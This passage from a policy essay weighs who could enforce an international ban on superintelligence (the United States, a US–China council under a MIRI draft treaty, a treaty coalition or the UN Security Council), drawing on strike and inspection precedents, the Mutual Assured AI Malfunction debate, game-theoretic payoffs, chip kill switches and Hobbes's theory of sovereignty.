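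Scher and colleagues list the 1998 bombing of Iraq among their precedents for Protective Actions. American and British aircraft attacked for four days after Iraq obstructed the inspectors, who left just before the bombing began. Iraq then kept them out for almost four years, so the bombing left both governments without their best source of information. Reports that American intelligence had used the inspections for spying made it even harder to send inspectors back.

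Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. They asked for more time, but the United States invaded, and it found no weapons stockpiles. The inspectors had better evidence than the governments that overruled them, which is a strong reason to let an agency visit a suspicious data centre before anyone bombs it.

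Sabotage did little lasting damage to Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them within months and let inspectors stay. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere. Corn and Jensen note that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has officially said so. The 2015 nuclear deal achieved more, because Iran shipped out about 98% of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspections until the United States left the deal three years later.

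Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft joined in nine days later. Early American estimates of the delay to the programme ranged from a few months to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. That is enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

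Eight months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes attacks that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and targeted its president. The paper adds that a strike on a girls' primary school in Minab reportedly killed nearly a hundred children, and it accuses Washington of treating the Security Council as a nuisance. Article XII would forbid a campaign for regime change, but a treaty clause might not have stopped one. Iranian politicians have since pushed for the country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

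Some strikes succeed, such as Israel's in 2007, which destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Syria never rebuilt it. One reason may be that Syria depended on foreign supplies and could not easily replace the reactor, whereas Iran could make its own centrifuges. A country that lost its AI chips would be more like Syria if nobody sold it new ones. Air strikes and export controls would therefore work better together than separately.

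Data centres are also easy to hit. In March 2026 Iranian drones reportedly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, describe this as probably the first direct military attack on a large American cloud company. But a finished model is a set of files that its owners can copy to another country before an attack. An enforcer would therefore have to strike before training finished, and preferably before it began, when a claim of self-defence is weakest.

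### What this means for each candidate

The United States could strike within hours, but it would usually have only a disputed claim to self-defence, and nobody could make it check its evidence first. It invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that proved wrong. If other governments came to accept such claims, they could use the same argument to justify attacking American laboratories.

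Joint enforcement would offer some protection against mistakes. If a strike needed the consent of both Washington and Beijing, each country's analysts would have to persuade sceptical counterparts in the other. Article XII removes this protection by letting any member act alone. The two governments would still need Security Council authorisation to make a preventive strike lawful. If they struck without it, either could veto a resolution condemning them, so they would probably escape punishment.

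A wider coalition could hold a vote, which would make an attack look less like one country acting alone. NATO did something similar in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without seeking Council authorisation, which Russia would have vetoed. An independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Under Article 53 of the Charter, regional organisations may not take enforcement action without the Council's approval, and a coalition that spanned several regions would have no better claim. Middle powers would also be unlikely to win a military conflict with the United States or China.

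The Security Council is the only candidate that could lawfully authorise an attack to prevent a distant danger. *A more secure world* recommends that it first consider how serious the threat is, whether the attack's main purpose is to stop it, whether every peaceful option has failed, whether the force is the minimum necessary, and whether the attack would probably do more good than harm. A coalition acting without the Council could adopt the same tests. They are stricter than Article XII, which does not require that an attack be likely to work.

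### Nuclear-armed targets

None of the countries bombed in these cases had nuclear weapons. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, Soviet officials sounded out US officials about an attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never attacked them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the two countries most likely to build superintelligence are both nuclear powers. It also warns that leaders could miscalculate in a crisis, when they would have to decide quickly while coping with a flood of AI-generated data.

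Conventional attacks on nuclear powers do not always lead to nuclear war. India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases in May 2025, and the next month Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. But a government might take greater risks to defend a data centre if it believed that the centre was about to give it unrivalled power, or that losing the centre would leave it at a rival's mercy.

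Whether such a strike could be worth the risk depends on the odds. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, or an expected 800 million deaths. If a nuclear war would kill 2 billion, a strike certain to prevent superintelligence would save lives on average as long as its chance of starting that war was below 40%. But if the suspected site has only a 5% chance of producing a superintelligence, expected deaths fall to 40 million and the acceptable risk of war falls to 2%. For someone as sure as Yudkowsky that superintelligence would kill everyone, the acceptable risk for the same site would be about 20%.

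Two governments could therefore look at the same satellite pictures, agree on what the site was for, and still disagree about whether to bomb it. The estimates also assume the strike works. If the other country had a second data centre, or had already copied the model, the attacker would risk nuclear war and might still face a superintelligence.

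## What happens when an enforcer breaks the ban

The United States and China are the countries best able to build superintelligence and to stop others from building it. If Brazil broke the ban, either of them could put heavy pressure on it, but nobody could put the same pressure on the United States or China.

Some people in Washington already want to race to human-level AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire it, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the recommendation as evidence that the idea was gaining influence.

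### A hegemon with nobody above it

If the United States enforced the ban alone, the first check on it would be its own law. Congress could prohibit superintelligence, but a president might still order a secret project. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet only a handful of the members of Congress who funded it knew what the money was for. Domestic checks might also fail once a superintelligence was built. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

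Foreign governments would also have to act early. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it had unrivalled power, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work.

Allies and employees, as well as courts and rivals, could resist a hegemon that broke the ban. Allies could withhold chipmaking machines, but existing data centres would keep running. Engineers could refuse to do the work. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google decided not to renew it, and the Pentagon turned to other companies. A refusal to build superintelligence might be more effective, because perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models.

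Insiders could also expose a secret project. The MIRI draft would void any non-disclosure agreement that prevented this. Under a purely American ban, an engineer would have no international body to tell and would risk prison for espionage by telling China. Exposure can come too late. When Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the agency had been doing so for more than a decade.

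### When the accused sits on the council

Under the MIRI draft, the two-member council acts only by consensus, and the articles on inspections and disputes do not bar an accused member from voting. Suppose Chinese intelligence suspects that the United States is training a forbidden model at an undeclared site in Nevada. China can demand an explanation, propose a challenge inspection and ask the council to find a violation, but the United States can block the inspection and the finding by voting no.

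China would still have its own intelligence and weapons. Its inspectors would work inside declared American data centres, and it could place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to do AI research. It could also attack the site under Article XII and then block a finding against itself, as the United States had. The council might therefore never rule on the violation or the attack.

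Military sites might be the easiest places to cheat. The draft allows different monitoring for different clusters, partly because armies and intelligence agencies may not want inspectors in their data centres. Scher and colleagues still want those sites checked, but acknowledge that unequal rules could seem unfair and weaken the agreement.

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles shows what can happen when no one can rule on disputes between two powers. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and a joint commission of the treaty's members could not settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which freed both countries to build the missiles. If China left an AI ban because of an American violation, both countries would be free to race to build superintelligence.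 Scher and colleagues say leaders may have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

If a council of two made the accused abstain, the accuser would decide alone, so the council would need more members, preferably some that depend on neither superpower. The fifteen-member council in MIRI's alternative treaty would meet that need, though it could not make a superpower obey.

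### Majority votes and vetoes

A treaty coalition that votes by majority can act against a powerful member. In November 2023 Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, after years of accusations, including that it had poisoned a former spy in England with a nerve agent.

Members of a treaty coalition may be lenient with one another. Germany had insisted on strict limits on government deficits for countries that adopted the euro. When Germany and France broke those limits, European finance ministers suspended the proceedings against them in November 2003. Each country could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. Middle powers might be just as lenient if Britain wanted an exemption for Google DeepMind.

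A permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions on itself, and it can also veto a resolution calling on it to comply with a court ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

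If no institution can stop a superpower from breaking the ban, its rivals might. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe how rivals could restrain one another without a common enforcer. They argue that a superintelligence would threaten every other state, whether its builder used it to dominate them or lost control of it. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

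The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM states would act before the danger arrived. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who sabotaged its project, because it fears the project's failure.

The possible measures escalate from spying and covert disruption to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and, finally, wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest gives the other government a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to discuss what would provoke sabotage, to accept inspections, and to avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that it looks like preparation for a race.

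MAIM describes what China could still do if the United States cheated on a ban, and what the United States could do if China cheated. It is not itself a ban, and it leaves room for slower AI progress. It is intended to prevent a destabilising race for some years, until countries could agree on something easier to verify.

### Whether threats of sabotage would work

A government can only threaten a project it knows about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* both doubt that states can reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and that security at most laboratories is lax enough for foreign spies to get in. But the size of a data centre reveals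 little about what the AI inside can do. Lax security would also make it easier to steal a model, which could help a third country break the ban.

David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the plan's reasoning is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government might not know when to carry out the threat.

There is also no obvious point at which to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks suggests making the red line an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks that would leave too little time to respond. AI also takes over research gradually, so a government could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

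Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between recursion and superintelligence, and that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. But faster AI research may be gradual and hard to notice, unlike a blackout.

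Even a well-timed attack might only delay a project. Abecassis estimates that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed progress without stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that delay is still useful, because protecting a project costs money that could have gone into research, and a government that refuses to stop reveals its intentions. This is a good defence of MAIM as a way to manage a race, but a weaker one of MAIM as a way to enforce a ban, because a ban would need the delays to continue for decades.

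The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. In the passages that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, call the threats "unilateral and coercive" and worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to dominate the world is the coercive act, and that racing for superintelligence creates the danger of war with or without MAIM.

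*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a race raises the risk of escalation, but argues that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. If American leaders did not see their own project as a threat to China, they would probably regard a Chinese attack on their data centres as plain aggression. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that states have mostly used sabotage in wartime, so peacetime attacks would also be unusual.

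Delaney's rough guesses imply about a 25% chance that the threat would succeed against the United States. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Even if the threat worked, the delay might be much shorter than a ban requires.

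Some experts doubt that superintelligence would bring unrivalled power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear forces, partly because nobody could test such an attack in realistic conditions. If he is right, a rival would have less reason to bomb an AI project out of fear of conquest. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so they might attack anyway.

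Other strategists would rather reduce the fear than use it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less reason to attack it. That resilience could calm a crisis, but it would also make the United States harder to stop if it broke a ban.

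Abecassis proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A ban would create such lines. An undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips is much easier to define and detect than an intelligence recursion, so MAIM would probably work better as a backup to a ban than as a substitute for one.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

How often rivals would need to carry out these threats depends on how much each wants to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

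The table shows what one country gains from each choice. The figures for the trust dilemma adapt an example from Katzke and Futerman.

| Game and choice | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: restrain | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 12 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma: restrain | 10 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 2 | 1 |

The games differ only in the value of racing while the rival holds back. That value is 12 in the prisoner's dilemma, higher than the 10 from mutual restraint, but only 2 in the trust dilemma.

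Katzke and Futerman argue that, even on the racers' own assumptions, a government would gain little from building superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage, rivals would have a strong reason to attack the project. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous if its builder lost control of it. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overturn the country's political system. A government that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

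In a trust dilemma, inspections do not have to be perfect. Suppose the United States puts the probability that China is obeying the ban at *p*. With the figures in the table, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better if *p* is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the extreme danger of a race makes a ban easier to keep, and that countries would seldom need to enforce it.

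In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that China is obeying the ban gives the United States no reason to obey it too. Such a dilemma could arise if a government cares mainly about staying ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out the harm from an uncontrolled AI and treats safety work only as something that slows progress, so it assumes that leaders ignore the danger without showing that they will.

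Confidence could have the same effect, because a government that thought it could control superintelligence and finish building it before anyone attacked would put a high value on racing alone. Katzke and Futerman also treat each country as a single actor. They count the end of American democracy as a loss for the United States, but a president or general who expected to control the superintelligence might see it as a gain.

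Fear of a rival can also lead a cautious government to race to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. They consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, so they race. If inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5%, they would do better to hold back. They would also hold back if they thought racing carried a separate 15% risk of a ruinous war, because that would bring the total risk from racing to nearly 24%.

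Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could provide that confidence. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones and the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Drawing on this work, Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need enormous, distinctive data centres. But Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because monitoring it would expose too many military and economic secrets.

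The disagreement arises partly because Vaynman and Volpe are discussing AI in general, while Katzke and Futerman mean one huge project. The MIRI draft's training limits are low enough to affect much of the ordinary AI industry, so Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies more to the draft than to a ban on only the largest projects.

### Shut-off switches and chips held abroad

To restrain members that leave the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest devices such as shut-off switches and chip locks that need regular approval from abroad. The same devices could also restrain the United States and China.

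A switch would make cheating less attractive by making a breakout less likely to succeed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 12. If a switch stopped three breakouts in four and left the violator with a payoff of 1 in those cases, the average payoff would fall to 3.75. Mutual restraint would then be the better choice, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma.

But a shutdown switch would create a new way to attack. In a crisis over Taiwan, Washington and Beijing might each fear that the other was about to shut down its data centres, and might act first. A temporary shutdown would be safer than a permanent one, because a government could undo a mistake. Locks that needed approval from both governments would let either one block the world's AI services, so requiring approval from, say, three out of five countries would be better.

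Neither device would affect chips that a government had hidden or secretly altered. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a competent government would take two to five years to develop. They think fitting them to existing chips could take another year or two. Rougher versions might be ready within months, but the United States and China have the engineers most likely to defeat them.

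Keeping chips in third countries would need less new technology. If the United States or China broke the ban, the host government could cut the power or seize the chips. Western governments similarly froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, mostly in Belgium. The freeze showed that smaller countries can withhold a nuclear power's property, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine. The United States and China would take the freeze into account when deciding where to put their chips.

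A host would also need protection, since a superpower could threaten it or seize the data centre by force. The best hosts would be countries that both superpowers trusted but neither could easily coerce, and there are few of those. Even then, neither superpower would likely send its military's chips abroad. The arrangement would be more practical for commercial data centres, where companies already use chips remotely.

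## Would any of these enforcers be a world sovereign?

An authority above both the United States and China could stop either of them from cheating. But it would have to be stronger than both, so nobody could protect other countries from it. Hobbes defended that kind of authority within a single country in *Leviathan* (1651), published after civil war in England.

### Hobbes's argument

In chapter 13, Hobbes imagines people living without a government. They are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with allies. They fight over possessions, safety and reputation. Even a peaceful person may attack first, because waiting for a neighbour to attack is riskier. Hobbes calls this condition war even on days when nobody fights. Nobody farms or builds, since others may seize the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

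When people rely on private judgement, an honest mistake can start a fight. Two neighbours can promise to leave each other alone, but each still decides for himself whether the other is about to break the promise. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that promises are only words unless some power can enforce them. He concludes that people have to authorise one person or assembly to judge for all of them and use their combined strength.

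He also thinks that a union under one command for a single war would not last. Once the members have beaten their enemy, or some of them come to see it as a friend, their interests diverge and they fight one another. The wartime alliances that MIRI takes as a model have this weakness. A ban could collapse in the same way if one government decided that superintelligence would be its ally.

In chapter 18 of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, the sovereign decides what peace requires, makes the laws, settles disputes, commands the army and chooses which doctrines people may teach. Subjects cannot replace the sovereign, and it cannot break the agreement that created it, because the subjects made that agreement only with one another. Hobbes thinks these powers must stay together, since a ruler who gave away the army could still pass judgement but could not make anyone obey.

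### Why Hobbes did not propose a world state

Kings have no common ruler either. Hobbes described them as being like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in one another's countries. But he did not ask them to submit to a world sovereign. He wrote that rulers who arm against each other also protect their subjects' work, which spares their subjects the misery of life without government. It was also much harder to destroy a state than to kill a person, and in 1651 no small country could destroy a large one overnight.

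Nuclear weapons changed that. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig argues that only a world state with a monopoly of war-making weapons could reliably prevent nuclear war. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of the Cold War, reached the same conclusion by 1960, though in 1947 he had warned that a world state might become a "totalitarian monster". He did not campaign for one, because neither superpower would submit to a government it could not control. In 1946 the American military chiefs held that even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating was not good enough.

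If MIRI is right about the danger, superintelligence fits Hobbes's premise even better. A weak country with enough chips could build a superintelligence and kill everyone, including the citizens of the strongest country, and no army could then protect them.

However, whether a ban needs a world state also depends on how easily violators can hide. Craig's argument relies on nuclear weapons being small and easy to conceal, whereas a data centre with 100,000 chips is large and hard to hide. An enforcer could therefore manage with less power than nuclear disarmament would require, as long as the forbidden work still needed a large site.

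### Five tests of sovereignty

Hobbes's account suggests five tests of sovereignty. A sovereign has the final judgement on whether someone has broken the rules, so nobody may lawfully act on a different view. It controls force, either by holding the weapons or by deciding who may use them. It can change the rules without its subjects' consent. Its subjects cannot lawfully withdraw from its authority. Its scope is open-ended, because it decides for itself what peace requires.

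The political scientist Alexander Wendt, whose definition of a world state Craig adopts, also requires that the state's subjects regard its use of force as legitimate. The table leaves legitimacy out because Hobbes does not require it. In his view, a conqueror whom the defeated agree to obey is as much a sovereign as a ruler whom people choose.

| Test | United States | United States and China, under the MIRI draft | Treaty coalition | UN Security Council |
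|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgement | No legal authority over other states, though weak ones may have to comply | Partly: the council rules on disputes, but members can act on their own evidence | Over members that agree to accept majority votes | Mostly, on threats to the peace |
| Control of force | The strongest armed forces, but no monopoly | No: members keep their forces and may use them against violators | No: members keep their forces | It can authorise force, but it has no army and states can still defend themselves |
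| Power to change the rules | Only its own laws, some of which reach foreign companies | Yes, for every member | Usually only with members' votes | Yes, by resolution, but it cannot amend the Charter |
| No lawful exit | There is no treaty to leave | Partly: members can leave, but can still face attack | Members can probably leave after giving notice | Nearly: the Charter has no exit clause |
| Scope | Whatever Washington chooses to enforce | AI, chips and related research | AI, under most proposals | Anything the Council calls a threat to the peace |

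None of the four passes every test. The Security Council comes closest in law, and the MIRI draft is the hardest to classify.

### How close the Security Council comes

Indonesia is the only country that has tried to leave the United Nations. It announced its withdrawal in January 1965 and returned in September 1966, and the UN treated its absence as a pause in cooperation. Leaving might not free a country from the Council's authority anyway, because under Article 2(6) of the Charter the UN must make non-members respect its principles as far as peace requires.

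The Council's power to make rules is newer. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Lawyers had long held that there was no world legislator, so Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, calls it revolutionary to describe the Council as one. Talmon accepts that the Council can make general laws, but only to keep the peace and only as far as necessary.

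The Council reached this point in stages. *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (Marschik 2005) describes how in the 1990s it began to administer territories, set up war crimes tribunals and draw borders, but always to deal with a particular conflict. The 2001 resolution was not limited in this way, and neither was Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, in 2004. Hou (2023) counts migrant smuggling as another subject on which the Council has made law.

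Wood and Sthoeger, in *The UN Security Council and International Law*, mention a view of the Council as a purely political body that no law binds, which is also how Hobbes saw his sovereign. In practice, courts have sometimes obstructed it. In 2001 the Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the European regulation freezing his assets because he had not had a fair chance to defend himself. The Council created an ombudsperson's office the following year to review such cases, and took Kadi off the list in 2012. A national court might similarly help a company that the Council accused of training a forbidden model.

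The veto limits the Council much more than courts do, because the five permanent members can act through it only when none of them objects. One could call these members jointly sovereign, since they can punish others and nobody can lawfully punish them. But in a serious quarrel among them, each goes back to acting on its own judgement, which is the condition Hobbes wanted a sovereign to end.

### The MIRI draft's mixed result

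The council in the MIRI draft easily passes the test on changing the rules, because two governments can amend the treaty for all its members. It partly passes the test on exit. A country can leave after a year's notice, but other members may still attack it if it then works towards superintelligence.

The treaty coalition fails the tests on judgement and force, because any member may attack on evidence it finds credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. Members agree on what to forbid, but each keeps the right to decide who has broken the ban. They also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. Hobbes would not have relied on that promise, because he argues in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that nobody can give up the right to resist a violent assault, since nobody could hope to gain by doing so.

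Technology could make the council much stronger. Scher and colleagues list remote switches as one possible monitoring method. The council could use them to disable chips whose use it could not verify. If every large cluster had such a switch, the council could stop most violators without an army. It could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips.

The council would look more sovereign to some countries than to others. Kenya would live under rules it could not vote on and might depend on chips two foreign governments could turn off. For the United States, the council would be closer to a contract with China, because it could do nothing without American consent.

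The obvious way to make the draft safer is to require members to win a vote before attacking anyone, so that they start fewer wars by mistake. But this would also make the council more like a sovereign, because it would have the final judgement that it now lacks, and members would have to trust it to act in time. This change is probably worth making if the voters include countries other than the two superpowers. If only Washington and Beijing voted, everyone else would lose the right to act without gaining a say.

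### Singletons and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of a "singleton" is broader than world government. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can defeat any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed it, enforced it and coordinated their actions through it.

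An enforcer that could stop AI projects but could not tax anyone or move a border would not be a world sovereign. But a one-sided ban might lead to a singleton. Of the four candidates, the United States has the weakest legal claim to rule other states. If it stopped everyone else from building superintelligence and then built one that it could control, it might no longer need a legal claim. Bostrom expects an agency with such a lead could prevent others from catching up.

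He sees large benefits in a good singleton, which could end arms races and solve other problems that separate states cannot. A bad one would be worse than a bad state because its people would have nowhere to emigrate, no rival could overtake it, and there would be no better-run countries to inspire reform. Surveillance might also let its ruler stay in power forever.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, gives a further reason to want strong global authority. It holds that continued invention will eventually produce something that almost certainly devastates civilisation, unless the world becomes much better governed. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from causing a catastrophe, and there is no reliable way to stop states from causing one.

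Preventing superintelligence might at first require only global government, because few organisations besides governments and large companies can afford the chips. If training became cheap enough for a small group, it would also require stronger policing. To show how far that policing could go, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software checking for suspicious behaviour. He did not recommend this, and he left open whether the benefits of stronger policing and global government would outweigh the risk of tyranny. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

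### Restraint without a ruler

A world sovereign may not be the only alternative to private judgement. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that people need protection from both anarchy and hierarchy, and takes the founding of the United States as a model. The American states joined a union strong enough to prevent war among them, but divided its powers so that no one could rule it alone. Deudney wants a similar "mutually restraining world government". It would have no foreign enemies, so it would not need the armies and secret services that governments can turn on their own people.

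The MIRI draft applies part of this idea to the United States and China. Each would inspect the other, and neither could relax the rules alone. But the other members could not restrain the two powers in the same way, so the arrangement would be a hierarchy for them.

Craig objects that Deudney's order would amount to American rule, because only the United States could set it up and enforce it. Russia and China would therefore refuse to join, and the new government would have to keep its armies to face them. A joint ban would meet the objection about American rule for China, which would have an equal vote. The objection about outside enemies applies to any ban that some countries refuse to join, because the enforcer needs spies and weapons to deal with those countries and could also use them against its own members.

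In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed an even looser arrangement, a league of free states that would keep the peace without being able to coerce its members. He argued that separate states, even with the danger of war, were better than one power that absorbed all the others. He thought laws weaken as a government spreads over more territory, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy.

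A ban with shared inspections and no penalties would resemble Kant's league. It could work if most governments already wanted to obey and needed only reassurance about the others. Hobbes would reply that it depends on promises nobody can enforce. This objection is stronger against a superintelligence ban than against a peace league, because a league can continue after one member starts a small war, while the world might not survive a single superintelligence.

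### Whether a narrow authority would stay narrow

Supporters of a ban can answer that its enforcer would deal only with AI and have no say over taxes, borders or religion. Bostrom's argument also requires only that an authority be able to handle the gravest dangers, not that it settle other disputes.

Hobbes gives a reason for doubt in chapter 18, where he argues that whoever has the right to an end also has the right to the means. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, the enforcer has to control chips and therefore the factories that make them. Better methods can substitute for chips, so the enforcer also has to restrict research, which means keeping track of researchers and perhaps discouraging them from travelling.

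The MIRI draft already goes far in this direction. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within one country, and the technical body would have to approve the move. That body could also order a country to gather its chips into fewer places. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and inspectors could monitor where those researchers worked. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Like Hobbes's sovereign, the enforcer would decide what people may teach, though only in one field.

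The number of people under supervision could also grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, that the main chip companies employ around a million, and that several million to tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A specialised regulator could supervise the technical staff of the leading AI companies, but supervising everyone with basic knowledge would take something closer to a police state.

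Better training methods would push the enforcer in that direction. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unsupervised. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the enforcer would have to cut that limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to keep the same level of safety. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor these, and that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. They want to restrict research partly to avoid having to monitor them. If the restrictions failed, the enforcer would have to either monitor people's home computers or let the ban lapse.

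International authorities do not always expand their remit. The chemical weapons agency has kept to chemical weapons since it began work in 1997, and the International Atomic Energy Agency still deals with nuclear technology. Governments sometimes give up controls too, as the United States did in 1996 when it relaxed rules that treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. But AI has far more uses than nerve gas, so an authority limited to AI could still affect hospitals, banks, schools and armies.

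Who decides an enforcer's limits probably matters more than how narrow they are at the start. An amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention fails if any member votes against it, so its agency cannot easily take on new subjects. The Security Council decides for itself what threatens the peace, and it has taken on more and more subjects. The MIRI draft is closer to the Security Council in this respect, because its technical body can widen the list of restricted research unless the United States or China objects.

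It would help if the enforcer's restrictions on new methods lapsed after a few months unless a majority of all members voted to keep them. The enforcer could still restrict a dangerous new method at once. The original limits would not expire, so members could not end the whole ban by failing to agree.

### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could use centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers to oppress people, but argue that an unrestrained race is much more dangerous to freedom. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A ban would leave time to create institutions that could control superintelligence, and rules such as shared oversight and publicity could limit abuse in the meantime.

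This reply is most persuasive to people who think a company could control a superintelligence. MIRI thinks nobody could, in which case a race would end in extinction and it would hardly matter who gained power. On either view, the reply gives a good reason to prefer a ban to a race. It does not show that the ban needs a two-member council, because a council of fifteen would also prevent a company from taking over the world.

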